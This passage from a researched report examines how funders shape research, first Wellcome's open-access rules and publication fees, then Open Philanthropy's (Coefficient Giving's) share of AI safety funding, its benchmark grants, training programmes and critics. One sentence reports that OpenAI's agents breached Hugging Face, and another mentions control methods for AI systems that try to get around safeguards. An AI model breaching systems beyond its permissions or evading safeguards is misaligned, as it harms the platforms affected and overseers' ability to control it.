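Scientists had been campaigning too. Harold Varmus, a former director of NIH, helped to found the Public Library of Science around 2000 to promote free access to papers. In early 2008 Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences voted unanimously to give the university the right to post faculty members' articles online unless they opted out. The vote wasn't a response to a Wellcome grant condition. Support for open access was growing among universities, legislatures and funders at the same time, so some kind of requirement would probably have spread without Wellcome.

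Wellcome's most likely contribution was to show that a requirement could work. In 2004, politicians in two countries recommended a requirement but failed to get one adopted. A year later, Wellcome had one that already applied to its grantees, with a deadline and a contract that dealt with publishers' objections. An official drafting a policy for a public funder could cite Wellcome's when publishers said a requirement was impractical. A small funder could plausibly influence larger ones this way, but confirming that this happened would require records of what officials at NIH and the research councils discussed before adopting their rules.

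The case for Wellcome's influence is strongest in Britain, where the research councils had a similar rule within about two years and worked with Wellcome on the archive. Even there, the councils had started drafting their policy after the House of Commons recommendation, before Wellcome's policy took effect.

### The cost of publishing

Open access often moves the cost of a journal from readers to authors. According to Shaw, fees can reach $12,850 per paper, and some publishers now require authors to pay if they want to avoid a delay. Relatively few journals let authors share the accepted manuscript immediately for free. *NIH open-access rule could cost researchers $104M a year, analysis finds* (Twenter, 2026) reports an estimate of the total cost of NIH's new rule. The $104 million is only about 0.2% of NIH's budget, but a single $12,850 fee would take nearly 6% of a year's money from an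 R01 grant of average size in 2007.

In *The NIH 2025 Public Access Policy*, Ryus and Melnick (2026) argue that the rule lets more people read science but may reduce the number who can afford to publish it. A scientist with a Wellcome grant can ask for help with the publishing fee, while a scientist at a poorly funded university may have to pay it from a small research budget or choose another journal. If rich funders pay whatever journals charge, publishers also have little reason to lower their fees.

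NIH said in 2025 that it would cap the publication costs it covers. It proposed to start the cap in January 2026, but had not announced a final decision when the University of Utah's *NIH Proposes New Limits on Allowable Publication Costs* appeared. In August 2026 Shaw wrote that federal grants could still pay publication fees, but that a proposed rule would stop them from covering any publication costs.

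Wellcome responded by limiting which publication fees it pays. Since January 2025 it has covered fees only at journals where every article is open access. It no longer pays subscription journals to make single articles free, even if the journal has promised to become fully open access. Its grantees can still publish in subscription journals if they make the accepted manuscript free on publication, and Wellcome will accept a preprint when they can't. Grantees can therefore publish without paying a fee, but Wellcome's coverage of "reasonable" fees at fully open-access journals still favours authors who have a funder.

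The Gates Foundation went further, announcing in March 2024 that it would stop paying fees for individual articles. It had spent about $6 million a year on these fees over a decade. Its open access officer, Ashley Farley, told SPARC that the fees were inequitable and that nobody understood why the foundation was "spending so much money to get so little in return". In January 2026, HHMI stopped paying subscription journals to make individual articles open access. It still covers fees at fully open access journals "until further notice", according to the Open Access Tracking Project's *Immediate Access to Research*, but plans to replace them with central payments for publishing services.

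### The four tests

Wellcome was early to require open access but did not come up with the idea, and it took the idea of daily genome release from scientists. It has been slower on preprints, which it strongly encourages but requires only when sharing them quickly would greatly benefit public health, such as during an outbreak. HHMI and the Gates Foundation require them more generally. Even before HHMI's rule, about 50% of its articles appeared first as preprints, compared with 13% across the life sciences, so the rule partly formalised what its scientists already did.

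Uptake is much stronger here than in the HHMI and polio cases. NIH enforces its rules with its own staff and money, and most major health research funders now require open access, according to *Top health research funders’ guidance on selecting journals for funded research*. These funders don't need Wellcome's grants. It is unclear how many of them would have acted at the same time without Wellcome's example, given the pressure from politicians and scientists.

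Wellcome hasn't withdrawn either rule. If it dropped its open access policy, NIH's would still cover far more papers, so the practice no longer depends on Wellcome. Its decision to stop paying subscription journals is a smaller test of whether its payments were producing compliance. If grantees keep publishing in those journals and make their manuscripts free, the grant condition was the main reason they complied. A fall in compliance would suggest that they had complied because Wellcome paid the journals.

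Resistance was hardest for those who needed something from the funders. Olson had an NIH grant, and Germany wanted to stay in the genome project. Celera had private money and could ignore the Bermuda rule, at least until it put its sequence in a public database. Publishers don't depend on Wellcome's grants either. They have often accepted open access but charged for it, which is one reason HHMI and the Gates Foundation now want scientists to share their work before a journal is involved.

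## How large Open Philanthropy's share of AI safety spending is

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their developers did not intend. The field is far smaller than biomedical research or global health, so one foundation can fund a much larger share of it.

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The couple's fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion that Open Philanthropy has given away, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 to reflect its growing work with other donors (Coefficient Giving, *2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026).

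Its AI safety grants have grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives totals of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, and says 2026 is on track to exceed $1 billion. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

### Share of philanthropic funding

Several other philanthropies support AI safety. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss non-profit, and Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The table gives rough figures for their AI safety funding, based on public grants and announced plans.

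| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Five smaller funders | $19 million | $30 million |
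| Total | $554 million | $1,780 million |

Open Philanthropy's share in 2025 was therefore:

s = 400 / 554 ≈ 72%

For 2026, Coefficient Giving's expected share is:

s = 1,000 / 1,780 ≈ 56%

Open Philanthropy's share falls by 16 percentage points even though its spending rises two and a half times, because the other funders' total rises fivefold, from $154 million to $780 million. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Open Philanthropy's share could fall further because of gifts from the AI company Anthropic, which has pledged 5% of its shares, and from its co-founders, who say they will give away 80% of theirs.

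The fall in Coefficient Giving's share depends heavily on guesses about how much Longview and the OpenAI Foundation give in 2026. Together they account for $600 million of the other funders' $780 million. Longview's figure is extrapolated from its giving in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation had announced about $130 million in grants by the summer and planned to give $1 billion across all causes, without saying how much would go to AI safety. If both gave only half the expected amount, Coefficient Giving's share would be 68%, not much lower than the year before.

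The $400 million figure for Open Philanthropy in 2025 is uncertain too. It is the sum of the public grants from two of its funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more generally, so it leaves out unpublished grants and probably includes some grants that have little to do with AI. Replacing it with the official $351 million lowers the share only to 70%. Some money is also counted twice, such as Coefficient Giving's grants to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants of its own. But removing all five smaller funders from the 2026 total would raise Coefficient Giving's share by only one percentage point.

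A bigger problem is that these are mostly commitments, which grantees may spend over several years. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, over two years, and $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, over three. Budget share should compare spending in the same period. Suppose Coefficient Giving pays out every year's commitments evenly over two years, while the other funders' money is all spent at once. Its spending in 2026 would then be half of the new $1 billion plus half of the previous year's $400 million, which gives:

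s = (500 + 200) / (700 + 780) ≈ 47%

If the other funders also spread their grants over two years, Open Philanthropy's share would be about 60%. The 56% estimate based on commitments could therefore be too high or too low, depending on how quickly each funder's grantees receive their money.

### Why published estimates differ

Benjamin Todd estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, first published in December 2024, that more than 50% of philanthropic AI safety funding came from Good Ventures through Open Philanthropy. This is compatible with the 72% figure, but the two measure slightly different things. Todd's estimate covers an earlier period, before Open Philanthropy doubled its AI safety grants, and counts Good Ventures' money, while the 72% counts everything Open Philanthropy directed.

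That second difference is growing. In 2025, more than $200 million of the $1 billion or so that Open Philanthropy directed, across all causes, came from donors other than Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving says this was more than double the year before. If those donors supplied the same fifth of its AI safety grants, Good Ventures' own share of AI safety philanthropy was:

s = (0.8 × 400) / 554 ≈ 58%

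The 58% is the share of funding the field would lose if Moskovitz and Tuna lost their fortune. The 72% is a better measure of how much of the money is subject to one organisation's judgement, because Open Philanthropy's staff helped choose the grants it includes.

Another comparison suggests that both figures could be too high. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists gave $9–15 billion to climate risk mitigation in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. This implies that AI safety and security received between $450 million and $750 million from philanthropists in 2024. Open Philanthropy's $168 million would have been 22% to 37% of that, well below Todd's estimate.

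$168 million would have been more than half of the total only if all philanthropic funding had been less than $336 million. The climate comparison most likely has a higher total because it defines the field more broadly, including many donors and projects that lists of specialist AI safety funders leave out. If those other donors gave as much in 2025 as the comparison implies for 2024, Open Philanthropy's official $351 million would have been 38% to 55% of the total.

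So the 72% is best read as Open Philanthropy's share of AI safety spending by funders who specialise in the field or have a programme for it. An organisation that works only on catastrophic risks from AI will mostly find its donors among these funders. A university group that studies the reliability of medical AI may have many other donors to ask, and its work counts as AI safety under some definitions.

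### Adding governments

The British government pays for AI safety through its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Longterm Wiki, which compiles figures of varying reliability, puts the institute's budget at £50 million a year, or about $65 million. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. The fund has more than £27 million, or about $35 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Adding both amounts to the philanthropic total for 2025 gives:

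s = 400 / (554 + 65 + 35) ≈ 61%

The same calculation for 2026 gives 53%.

Counting the whole Alignment Project as one year of spending by governments overstates their share, because the fund pays for projects of varying length and its backers also include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences. An institute may also spend less than its budget. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that government AI safety institutes have had a hard time keeping staff.

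But the British figures leave out much other public funding. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the European Union's AI Office both work on the risks of advanced AI, as do institutes in Canada and Australia. Public research councils also fund relevant work at universities, often under headings such as computer security or machine learning. It is hard to say how much of a regulator's budget belongs in the total, since the same official may check both a company's safety tests and its copyright policy.

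It is easier to calculate how much governments would have to spend to change the answer. With G for all government spending, Open Philanthropy's share in 2025 falls to half when:

400 / (554 + G) = 0.5

This gives G = $246 million, and $220 million for 2026. Two more institutes with budgets like Britain's would bring government spending to about $230 million, just below the $246 million threshold and just above the $220 million one. Given how rough the philanthropic figures are, Coefficient Giving is therefore about as likely as not to pay for most of the AI safety work outside companies in 2026.

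All these totals omit China, for which nobody has good numbers, so the shares describe AI safety outside China. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, a group that follows Chinese work on AI safety, counted 57 papers on the safety of the most advanced systems in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. Many of the research groups are at universities, but there are no targeted funding figures for this work.

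This boundary is useful for asking who pays for safety research that AI companies don't control. For that purpose, it might be better to leave out the OpenAI Foundation, because it has a large financial interest in OpenAI. Without the foundation's expected $250 million, Coefficient Giving's 2026 share of philanthropic and government money rises from 53% to 61%. A group that wants to investigate OpenAI's models may not consider the foundation a real alternative to Coefficient Giving, even if the foundation would fund the group.

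### Adding companies

AI companies employ many safety researchers, but none publishes a safety budget comparable to a foundation's grants. The best available way to estimate their spending is to multiply the number of safety staff by the average cost per person, then add the cost of the computing power they use.

The headcount comes from Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, which describes it as a rough estimate. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked full-time on safety, or 3.4%. OpenAI reportedly had around 200 safety staff, and xAI had two or three. It is unclear which jobs Olson counted, and safety staff could plausibly include people who write policies, moderate content or attack a model to find its weaknesses.

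For the cost of each person, EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* gives rough bands that run from $100,000 for a junior researcher to $1.5 million for a senior one at a leading company or university. A low estimate might use $300,000, the bottom of its band for mid-level researchers:

373 × $0.3 million ≈ $112 million

A high estimate might use $1.5 million and assume that computing costs as much as the staff:

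373 × $1.5 million × 2 ≈ $1,119 million

The doubling is a guess, since companies don't report how much computing power their safety teams use. It is reasonable for a high estimate because testing and retraining large models takes a lot of computing power, and Coefficient Giving encourages its own grantees to ask for larger computing budgets. The high estimate could also be right with no spending on computing if the average safety employee cost $3 million. Coefficient Giving says that some of the people it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at big AI companies.

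The table shows all three boundaries. It uses the same company estimates for both years because the headcount dates from March 2026, and the only government money it includes is British.

| Field boundary | Total in 2025 | Share in 2025 | Total in 2026 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | $554 million | 72% | $1,780 million | 56% |
| Philanthropy and governments | $654 million | 61% | $1,880 million | 53% |
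| All of these plus companies, low estimate | $766 million | 52% | $1,992 million | 50% |
| All of these plus companies, high estimate | $1,773 million | 23% | $2,999 million | 33% |

If company spending is included, Open Philanthropy's share of AI safety spending in 2025 could have been anywhere from about half to less than a quarter. The high estimate of company spending may still be too low, because it leaves out other companies, such as Microsoft and Meta, and employees who spend only part of their time on safety. If including them doubled the effective headcount, the high estimate would also double, and Open Philanthropy's share in 2025 would fall to 14%.

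Under the high estimate in the table, the share rises from 23% in 2025 to 33% in 2026, but only because company spending is assumed to stay the same. The share would have stayed at 23% if companies had spent about $2.6 billion on safety in 2026, 2.3 times as much as in 2025. That is possible, given how quickly pay and computing costs are rising. So it is unclear whether Coefficient Giving's share of all AI safety spending is rising or falling, though its share of philanthropic spending on AI safety is probably falling.

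Companies' publications provide another rough guide to their priorities. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) examined 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. An AI model estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety. The proportion of safety work fell over time at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI, which goes against Anthropic's reputation as the more safety-minded company.

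But a company's proportion of safety papers is a poor measure of its safety spending. The study missed many of Anthropic's safety posts because the company puts them on a separate site. Companies also rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, which makes safety look like a larger part of their work than it is. And a paper that took two people a month counts as much as one that took a large team a year. Multiplying a company's research budget by its proportion of safety papers would therefore give a precise-looking estimate of its safety spending with almost no basis.

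Most AI safety researchers probably work outside the four companies. EA Crux Project estimates that 2,000 to 3,500 people work full-time on AI safety research worldwide. If so, the four companies employ 11% to 19% of them. The two counts may be based on different definitions of safety work, and company researchers probably cost more than the rest, so the companies' share of spending could be much larger than their share of people.

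The balance is different again for technical research alone, without policy work or training for people entering the field. Open Philanthropy's technical safety team more than tripled its grants, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving. If most of the companies' safety staff do technical work, the companies spent somewhere between slightly less than $157 million and seven times that amount on it. Open Philanthropy may well have paid for most of the policy work and a minority of the technical research in 2025.

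The widest boundary is the right one for estimating how many people are trying to make the next generation of models safe. It is less useful for predicting what would happen to a non-profit that lost its grant, because it includes the salaries of OpenAI's staff, which aren't available to non-profits as grants. The non-profit's researchers could apply for jobs at OpenAI, but the non-profit would still close. The philanthropic share is more informative about the non-profit's prospects and closer to a share of discretionary money, although some of that money is already committed. Once Coefficient Giving has promised Epoch AI $68 million over three years, for example, it can't easily give that money to someone else in the second year.

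### Dependence of individual grantees

Some organisations depend on Coefficient Giving far more than its average share of spending across the field suggests. According to Coefficient Giving, many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. This matters most in policy work, where a group's donors affect how politicians see it. For example, a conservative think tank benefits from recognisably conservative funders, and a group working on European law benefits from European ones.

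Reaching that goal can be difficult. If Good Ventures pays 80% of a think tank's $10 million budget, the think tank has to raise its income from everyone else from $2 million to $8 million to bring that share down to half without giving up any of Good Ventures' money. It could instead keep its budget at $10 million and replace $3 million of Good Ventures' money with money from new donors, but many donors would rather not pay for work that already has a funder.

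Once a grantee reaches its limit, each extra dollar from another donor lets it accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving describes this as an implicit match, and has occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches as well. New donors can therefore reduce Open Philanthropy's budget share by less than their donations alone would. If they had added $100 million to the field in 2025 and Good Ventures had matched all of it, Open Philanthropy's share of philanthropy would have fallen from 72% to 66%, compared with 61% without the match. In both cases, grantees would have had the same new donors to fall back on if Open Philanthropy had asked for something they didn't want to do.

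## Open Philanthropy's effect on the questions, people and institutions of AI safety

Open Philanthropy paid for most of the philanthropic work on AI safety in 2025, but researchers might have wanted to do much of that work anyway. Judging its agenda-setting power requires looking at what its grants funded and whether anyone other than its grantees adopted the results. Many of its successes are known from its own reports, so outside confirmation is especially important.

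### Calls for proposals and the weight on testing

Open Philanthropy steers research partly through calls for proposals, which invite researchers to apply for money to work on a named topic. One call asked for benchmarks to measure how well AI agents perform consequential real-world tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring method, used to compare models. Agents are AI systems that can take many steps on their own, such as running a program and reacting to the result.

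That call had a large effect on the mix of grants. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (22tom, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, sorted the grants in Open Philanthropy's public database by topic. Of the $28 million in technical AI safety grants listed for 2024, 68% was for benchmarks and other evaluations, which test what models can do and how they behave. The rest was split among areas such as interpretability, the study of how models work inside.

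The 68% figure is rough. 22tom classified most grants by their names alone and warned of errors, and the post appeared in October, before the year ended. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) gives full-year totals of about $25 million for benchmarks and $50 million for all technical safety research, which makes the share about half.

The same correction weakens the post's other main finding, a fall in technical grants outside evaluations. 22tom counted $62.1 million of these grants in 2022 and projected $10.8 million for 2024, a fall of 83%. Berger's totals leave about $25 million for such work in 2024, so the fall was closer to 60%. A commenter pointed out that some of the money for training researchers also came from a separate team's budget.

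22tom worried that the testing would show when dangerous systems had arrived without stopping anyone from building them. Another reader thought the emphasis was a mistake because government institutes were already concentrating on evaluations. In the comments on *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker agreed with most of the analysis and confirmed that many of the year's grants had come from the benchmark call. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had therefore shaped about half of its technical grants that year through a single decision about what to invite.

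Open Philanthropy soon put more emphasis on choosing the subjects itself, though applicants still designed their own projects. By March 2025 it had a new call open that offered at least $40 million for technical safety research and listed the directions it found most promising. Its policy team had also launched a call covering six subjects.

### From a grant to a government's tests

Two benchmarks from the 2024 call, Cybench and LAB-Bench, show how a grant can affect the way governments and companies test AI.

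Cybench is a benchmark that measures the hacking ability of AI models. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* records a $2,937,000 grant to Stanford University in July 2024 for a project led by the computer scientist Percy Liang. Cybench consists of 40 tasks from professional-level hacking competitions, in areas such as cryptography and web security. Its designers also broke the tasks into smaller steps, so testers can see how far a model gets before it fails. Anthropic and the American and British government institutes that test AI have used Cybench on advanced models.

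FutureHouse, a non-profit that aims to build AI systems capable of doing science, made LAB-Bench, which tests practical knowledge of biology research. FutureHouse received $2,946,250 over two years from March 2024, according to Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development*. According to the paper *LAB-Bench*, FutureHouse released 80% of the questions and kept the other 20% private to check whether models had already seen the public ones in training.

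Coefficient Giving says that testers use both benchmarks before companies release new models. One of them, *LAB-Bench*, is in Inspect Evals, the British government's public library of AI tests, and can be run with a few commands. That gives the claim some support and is good evidence that people outside Open Philanthropy found the benchmark useful, but it doesn't show how often the government's institute runs it or whether a result ever delayed a release.

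The British government set up its institute for testing AI models in November 2023, before either grant, so these grants did not persuade it to start testing. Open Philanthropy supplied tools that the institute would otherwise have had to build, buy or do without. The choice of tool still matters, because a company that expects its model to be tested on hacking competitions will pay attention to the model's score on them.

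Cybench was also one of several cybersecurity benchmarks that Open Philanthropy funded. Its grant pages list $2.1 million for the *New York University LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*, $1.7 million for the *University of Maryland LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*, $800,000 for the *University of Illinois Foundation LLM Hacking Benchmarks* and $400,000 for the *Straumli LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark*. With Cybench, the five cost $7.9 million. If Cybench were the only one that testers came to use widely, $7.9 million would be a fairer estimate of what that success cost than the $2.9 million spent on Cybench alone.

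Liang was also already known to Open Philanthropy, whose *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* describes a four-year grant of $1.3 million that began in 2017. By 2024 he led a well-known laboratory that could probably have found money for a hacking benchmark elsewhere, though perhaps not as quickly. The early grant is better evidence of foresight, since far fewer funders were interested in AI safety in 2017.

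### What it costs to change a researcher's topic

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how far a call for proposals can move researchers who already have a speciality, using 453 calls that NIH issued from 2006 to 2009. A typical call set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Myers had data on which scientists applied and what they had published before.

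To find how far each scientist would have to move, Myers used an algorithm that compares two texts and rates them as more similar when they share terms, especially rare ones. A call that closely resembled a scientist's earlier papers would require little change. Myers then treated applying as a decision in which the scientist weighs the expected value of the money, W, against the cost of applying and changing direction, C. The scientist applies if:

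W − C > 0

Scientists apply less often for funding on topics further from their earlier work, because switching to those topics is harder. They apply more often when more money is offered. Myers compared these two effects to estimate how much extra money offsets a given distance from earlier work.

The answer was a lot. Moving a scientist by one standard deviation, a common statistical measure of spread, took four times the money, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Those two figures imply a starting point of about $333,000 a year:

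1,000,000 / (4 − 1) ≈ 333,000

One standard deviation is a fairly small change of subject. In an example from Myers's appendix, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A very similar next project would test a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and an average one would test a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. It takes the fourfold increase to make up for that difference.

In another version of the estimate, from *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers 2019), a scientist would expect about $4 million in return for changing their work by 30%. To measure the grants' effects, Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of NIH's budget limits. Those who won grants published more than those who didn't, and their papers were closer to the grant call's topic, but both effects faded after four to five years.

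These numbers don't transfer directly to AI safety. Two differences suggest that moving an AI researcher to a new topic would cost less. Biologists often need pieces of equipment that cost more than $100,000 each, while a computer scientist who changes topics can usually keep the same machines. NIH also tends to issue calls for subjects that scientists have neglected, whereas AI safety has become more popular. But salaries at AI companies tend to raise the cost, because a researcher who could earn millions there may need a large offer to work on anything else.

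The benchmark grants ranged from $400,000 to $2.9 million, less than Myers's estimate of what a 30% change would cost. If that estimate is even roughly right for computer scientists, the call would have mostly attracted groups whose work was already close to what Open Philanthropy wanted. That fits the pattern in biology, where similarity to a scientist's past work mattered much more than the money on offer, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). The grants may still be worth the money, since Myers found that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost of targeted research.

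A better check would be to follow the benchmark grantees until about 2029. If they have gone back to their old topics by then, Open Philanthropy will have paid for some useful tests but not lastingly changed what those groups study.

### Training people before they specialise

It should cost a funder less to influence people who haven't yet chosen a speciality, and Open Philanthropy has funded several programmes that introduce them to AI safety. One of these, MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors. By early 2025 it was training more than 100 a year, according to Berger. MATS reports that 80% of its graduates find work in the field, some with AI companies or the US government.

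If so, MATS produces at least 80 AI safety workers a year. That would be 2% to 4% of the 2,000 to 3,500 full-time researchers worldwide that EA Crux Project estimates, which is a lot for a single programme. But the 80% figure is MATS's own, repeated by Coefficient Giving, and people apply to MATS because they are already interested in AI safety. If 60 out of every 100 applicants who narrowly missed a place found work in the field anyway, MATS would have added 20 people for every 100 it trained, rather than 80. MATS could measure its effect by tracking those applicants, the comparison that Azoulay and colleagues wanted to make for HHMI.

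BlueDot Impact reaches more people, at an earlier stage. More than 4,500 students and professionals have enrolled in its online courses, according to Coefficient Giving, and some now work at the United Nations, the British institute and major AI companies. An online course takes much less time than a research programme, so its effect on a typical student's career is probably smaller. Someone at the United Nations may also have taken the course because of a job they already had. Measuring the effect would require comparing how many students changed jobs or research topics after the course with how many similar people did so without taking it.

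Open Philanthropy has also funded the Horizon fellowships, which place people with technical knowledge in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks in Washington. The fellows could have a large influence for their number, because even a few advisers can affect which proposals a busy legislator reads. Politico raised this concern in October 2023, when it reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for a network of AI advisers in Washington. An office can ignore a fellow's advice, but may find it hard to judge that advice if it has no other AI specialist.

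Graduates of MATS, a programme that philanthropy supported, take what they learned about AI safety from its mentors to employers that Open Philanthropy doesn't fund, such as OpenAI or governments. Companies can therefore outspend Open Philanthropy on research and still get some of their staff, and some of their ideas about which problems matter, from people it helped to train.

### Organisations it backed early

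Some organisations that Open Philanthropy backed have become standard sources of information or expertise. According to Coefficient Giving, the British government and the 2025 International AI Safety Report have cited Epoch AI, which started in 2022, and The New York Times gave it one of its Good Tech Awards for 2024. Other early grants supported Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which tracks AI investment and computer chips, and work on AI security at the think tanks RAND and the Center for a New American Security.

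Open Philanthropy also supported the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems act in line with human interests. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* records a grant of $1.25 million over two years, after one in March 2022. The November grant was for general support, which leaves the recipient much freer to choose its questions than a grant earmarked for a benchmark.

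Redwood Research is the best example of a grantee's idea spreading. It developed methods for keeping AI systems under control even if they try to get around the safeguards, and Coefficient Giving says that the British institute now works on this too. Outside evidence also suggests that a leading company values Redwood's expertise. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to investigate after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

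The grants have since become much larger. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit founded the month before by the British institute's former chief scientist. Resolution wants to develop more rigorous ways of making AI systems safe, using AI to speed up theory and experiments. Berger called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The commitment is slightly larger than the $157 million total of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants in 2025.

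According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution gets a base of $108 million and another $52 million if it hires well enough and needs the computing power. Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now, though Resolution hopes to raise money from others once it has results. Only six weeks passed between their first conversation and confirmation of the grant.

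A new organisation with one funder has little to fall back on if that funder withdraws. If Coefficient Giving later asked for a change in direction, Resolution would probably find it harder to refuse than FAR.AI, a research group whose backers also include Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). But Resolution's founders came with their own plan and probably had other good job offers. Coefficient Giving may have made their plan possible without changing it. That would still affect the field by moving researchers and computing power towards the plan.

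Resolution also gains some influence of its own. The base includes a small budget for grants to other researchers and to services the field shares, so Resolution's staff will decide where part of the money goes.

Through *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving is also looking for founders to start organisations that take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". This gives a funder more say than an open call does, because the funder chooses the problem before any researcher is involved, rather than picking among problems that researchers propose. Good founders still have some bargaining power, because they are scarce and can turn the offer down.

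### Why a few grantmakers decide so much

Coefficient Giving has had more money for AI safety than its staff could give away. In spring 2026 it was hiring grantmakers and expected each to direct more than $30 million, and perhaps more than $100 million, in their first year. At those rates, 10 to 33 people could direct $1 billion, about what it expects to grant in 2026. It often hires fewer grantmakers than it planned, and when it is one short, some of the money may go ungranted for another year.

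The shortage affects which questions get money. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had recognised early that protecting AI models from theft was important, but that for years no one on its staff was clearly responsible for the work. He also wrote that spending on technical safety had been "too slow" in 2024 because Open Philanthropy had been disappointed with its earlier technical grants and had struggled to hire senior people. A search for an experienced outsider to lead the technical grants failed, and someone already on the staff took over in late 2024.

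A strong group can miss out on funding without anyone rejecting its proposal, because the application is in a queue or because a grantmaker looked at it recently and has no time to look again. Bachrach and Baratz would have recognised this as a nondecision. It comes from a lack of time rather than a wish to keep an issue off the agenda, but the effect on a researcher is much the same.

Finding gaps and recruiting founders worsens the staff shortage because it takes far more staff time per dollar than responding to applications. Coefficient Giving closed one of its calls for proposals partly to free up time for this work. This shift means that its staff make decisions about which projects to pursue that applicants would otherwise make.

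The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses less permanent staff time by recruiting people who know the field as temporary grantmakers, who spend a month or two investigating applicants. This also spreads decisions among more people. Coefficient Giving's staff have argued that their own work needs more context, since they often plan a new organisation before there is anyone to fund. They also have private information about grantees that a temporary recruit might lack. These are reasonable grounds for keeping experienced staff, but they also make the staff's judgement hard for outsiders to check.

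Other donors' judgement isn't always independent of Open Philanthropy's. By October 2025 it was advising more than 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety and security, so its staff had some influence over where that money went too.

### What critics object to

Some critics think that Open Philanthropy's money has made a narrow group of people the recognised experts on AI. Greenwood (2026) makes this point satirically in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, which describes an imaginary country that ignores experienced aviation engineers and pays recent graduates and bloggers to worry about superintelligent dogs flying drones into people. The money creates a profession of "Drone Safety Researchers" who focus on an unlikely danger, while ordinary accidents get little attention.

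The comparison is unfair to some of the grants. Open Philanthropy has paid established computer scientists and think tanks, and the dangers it asks them to measure include ordinary ones such as hacking. It also funded a benchmark led by Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark*. The satire applies better to the training programmes, which can recruit people at the start of their careers and introduce them to the field's existing ideas about what is dangerous.

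Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors made a more careful version of this argument in the journal First Monday in 2024. They described AI safety as a community whose research and recruitment reinforce each other through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. On this view, a funder could shape the field's beliefs by paying for the places where newcomers learn what to worry about. This is close to the kind of power Lukes described, but it is hard to distinguish from the influence of a community that has good arguments and wants to share them.

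Fortune (2025) reports that Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the culture of the technology industry, documented hundreds of groups calling for strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. She traced much of their money to a few donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The donors include Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By her count, these donors had spent more than $1 billion on risks from AI, and Open Philanthropy was "by far" the largest donor.

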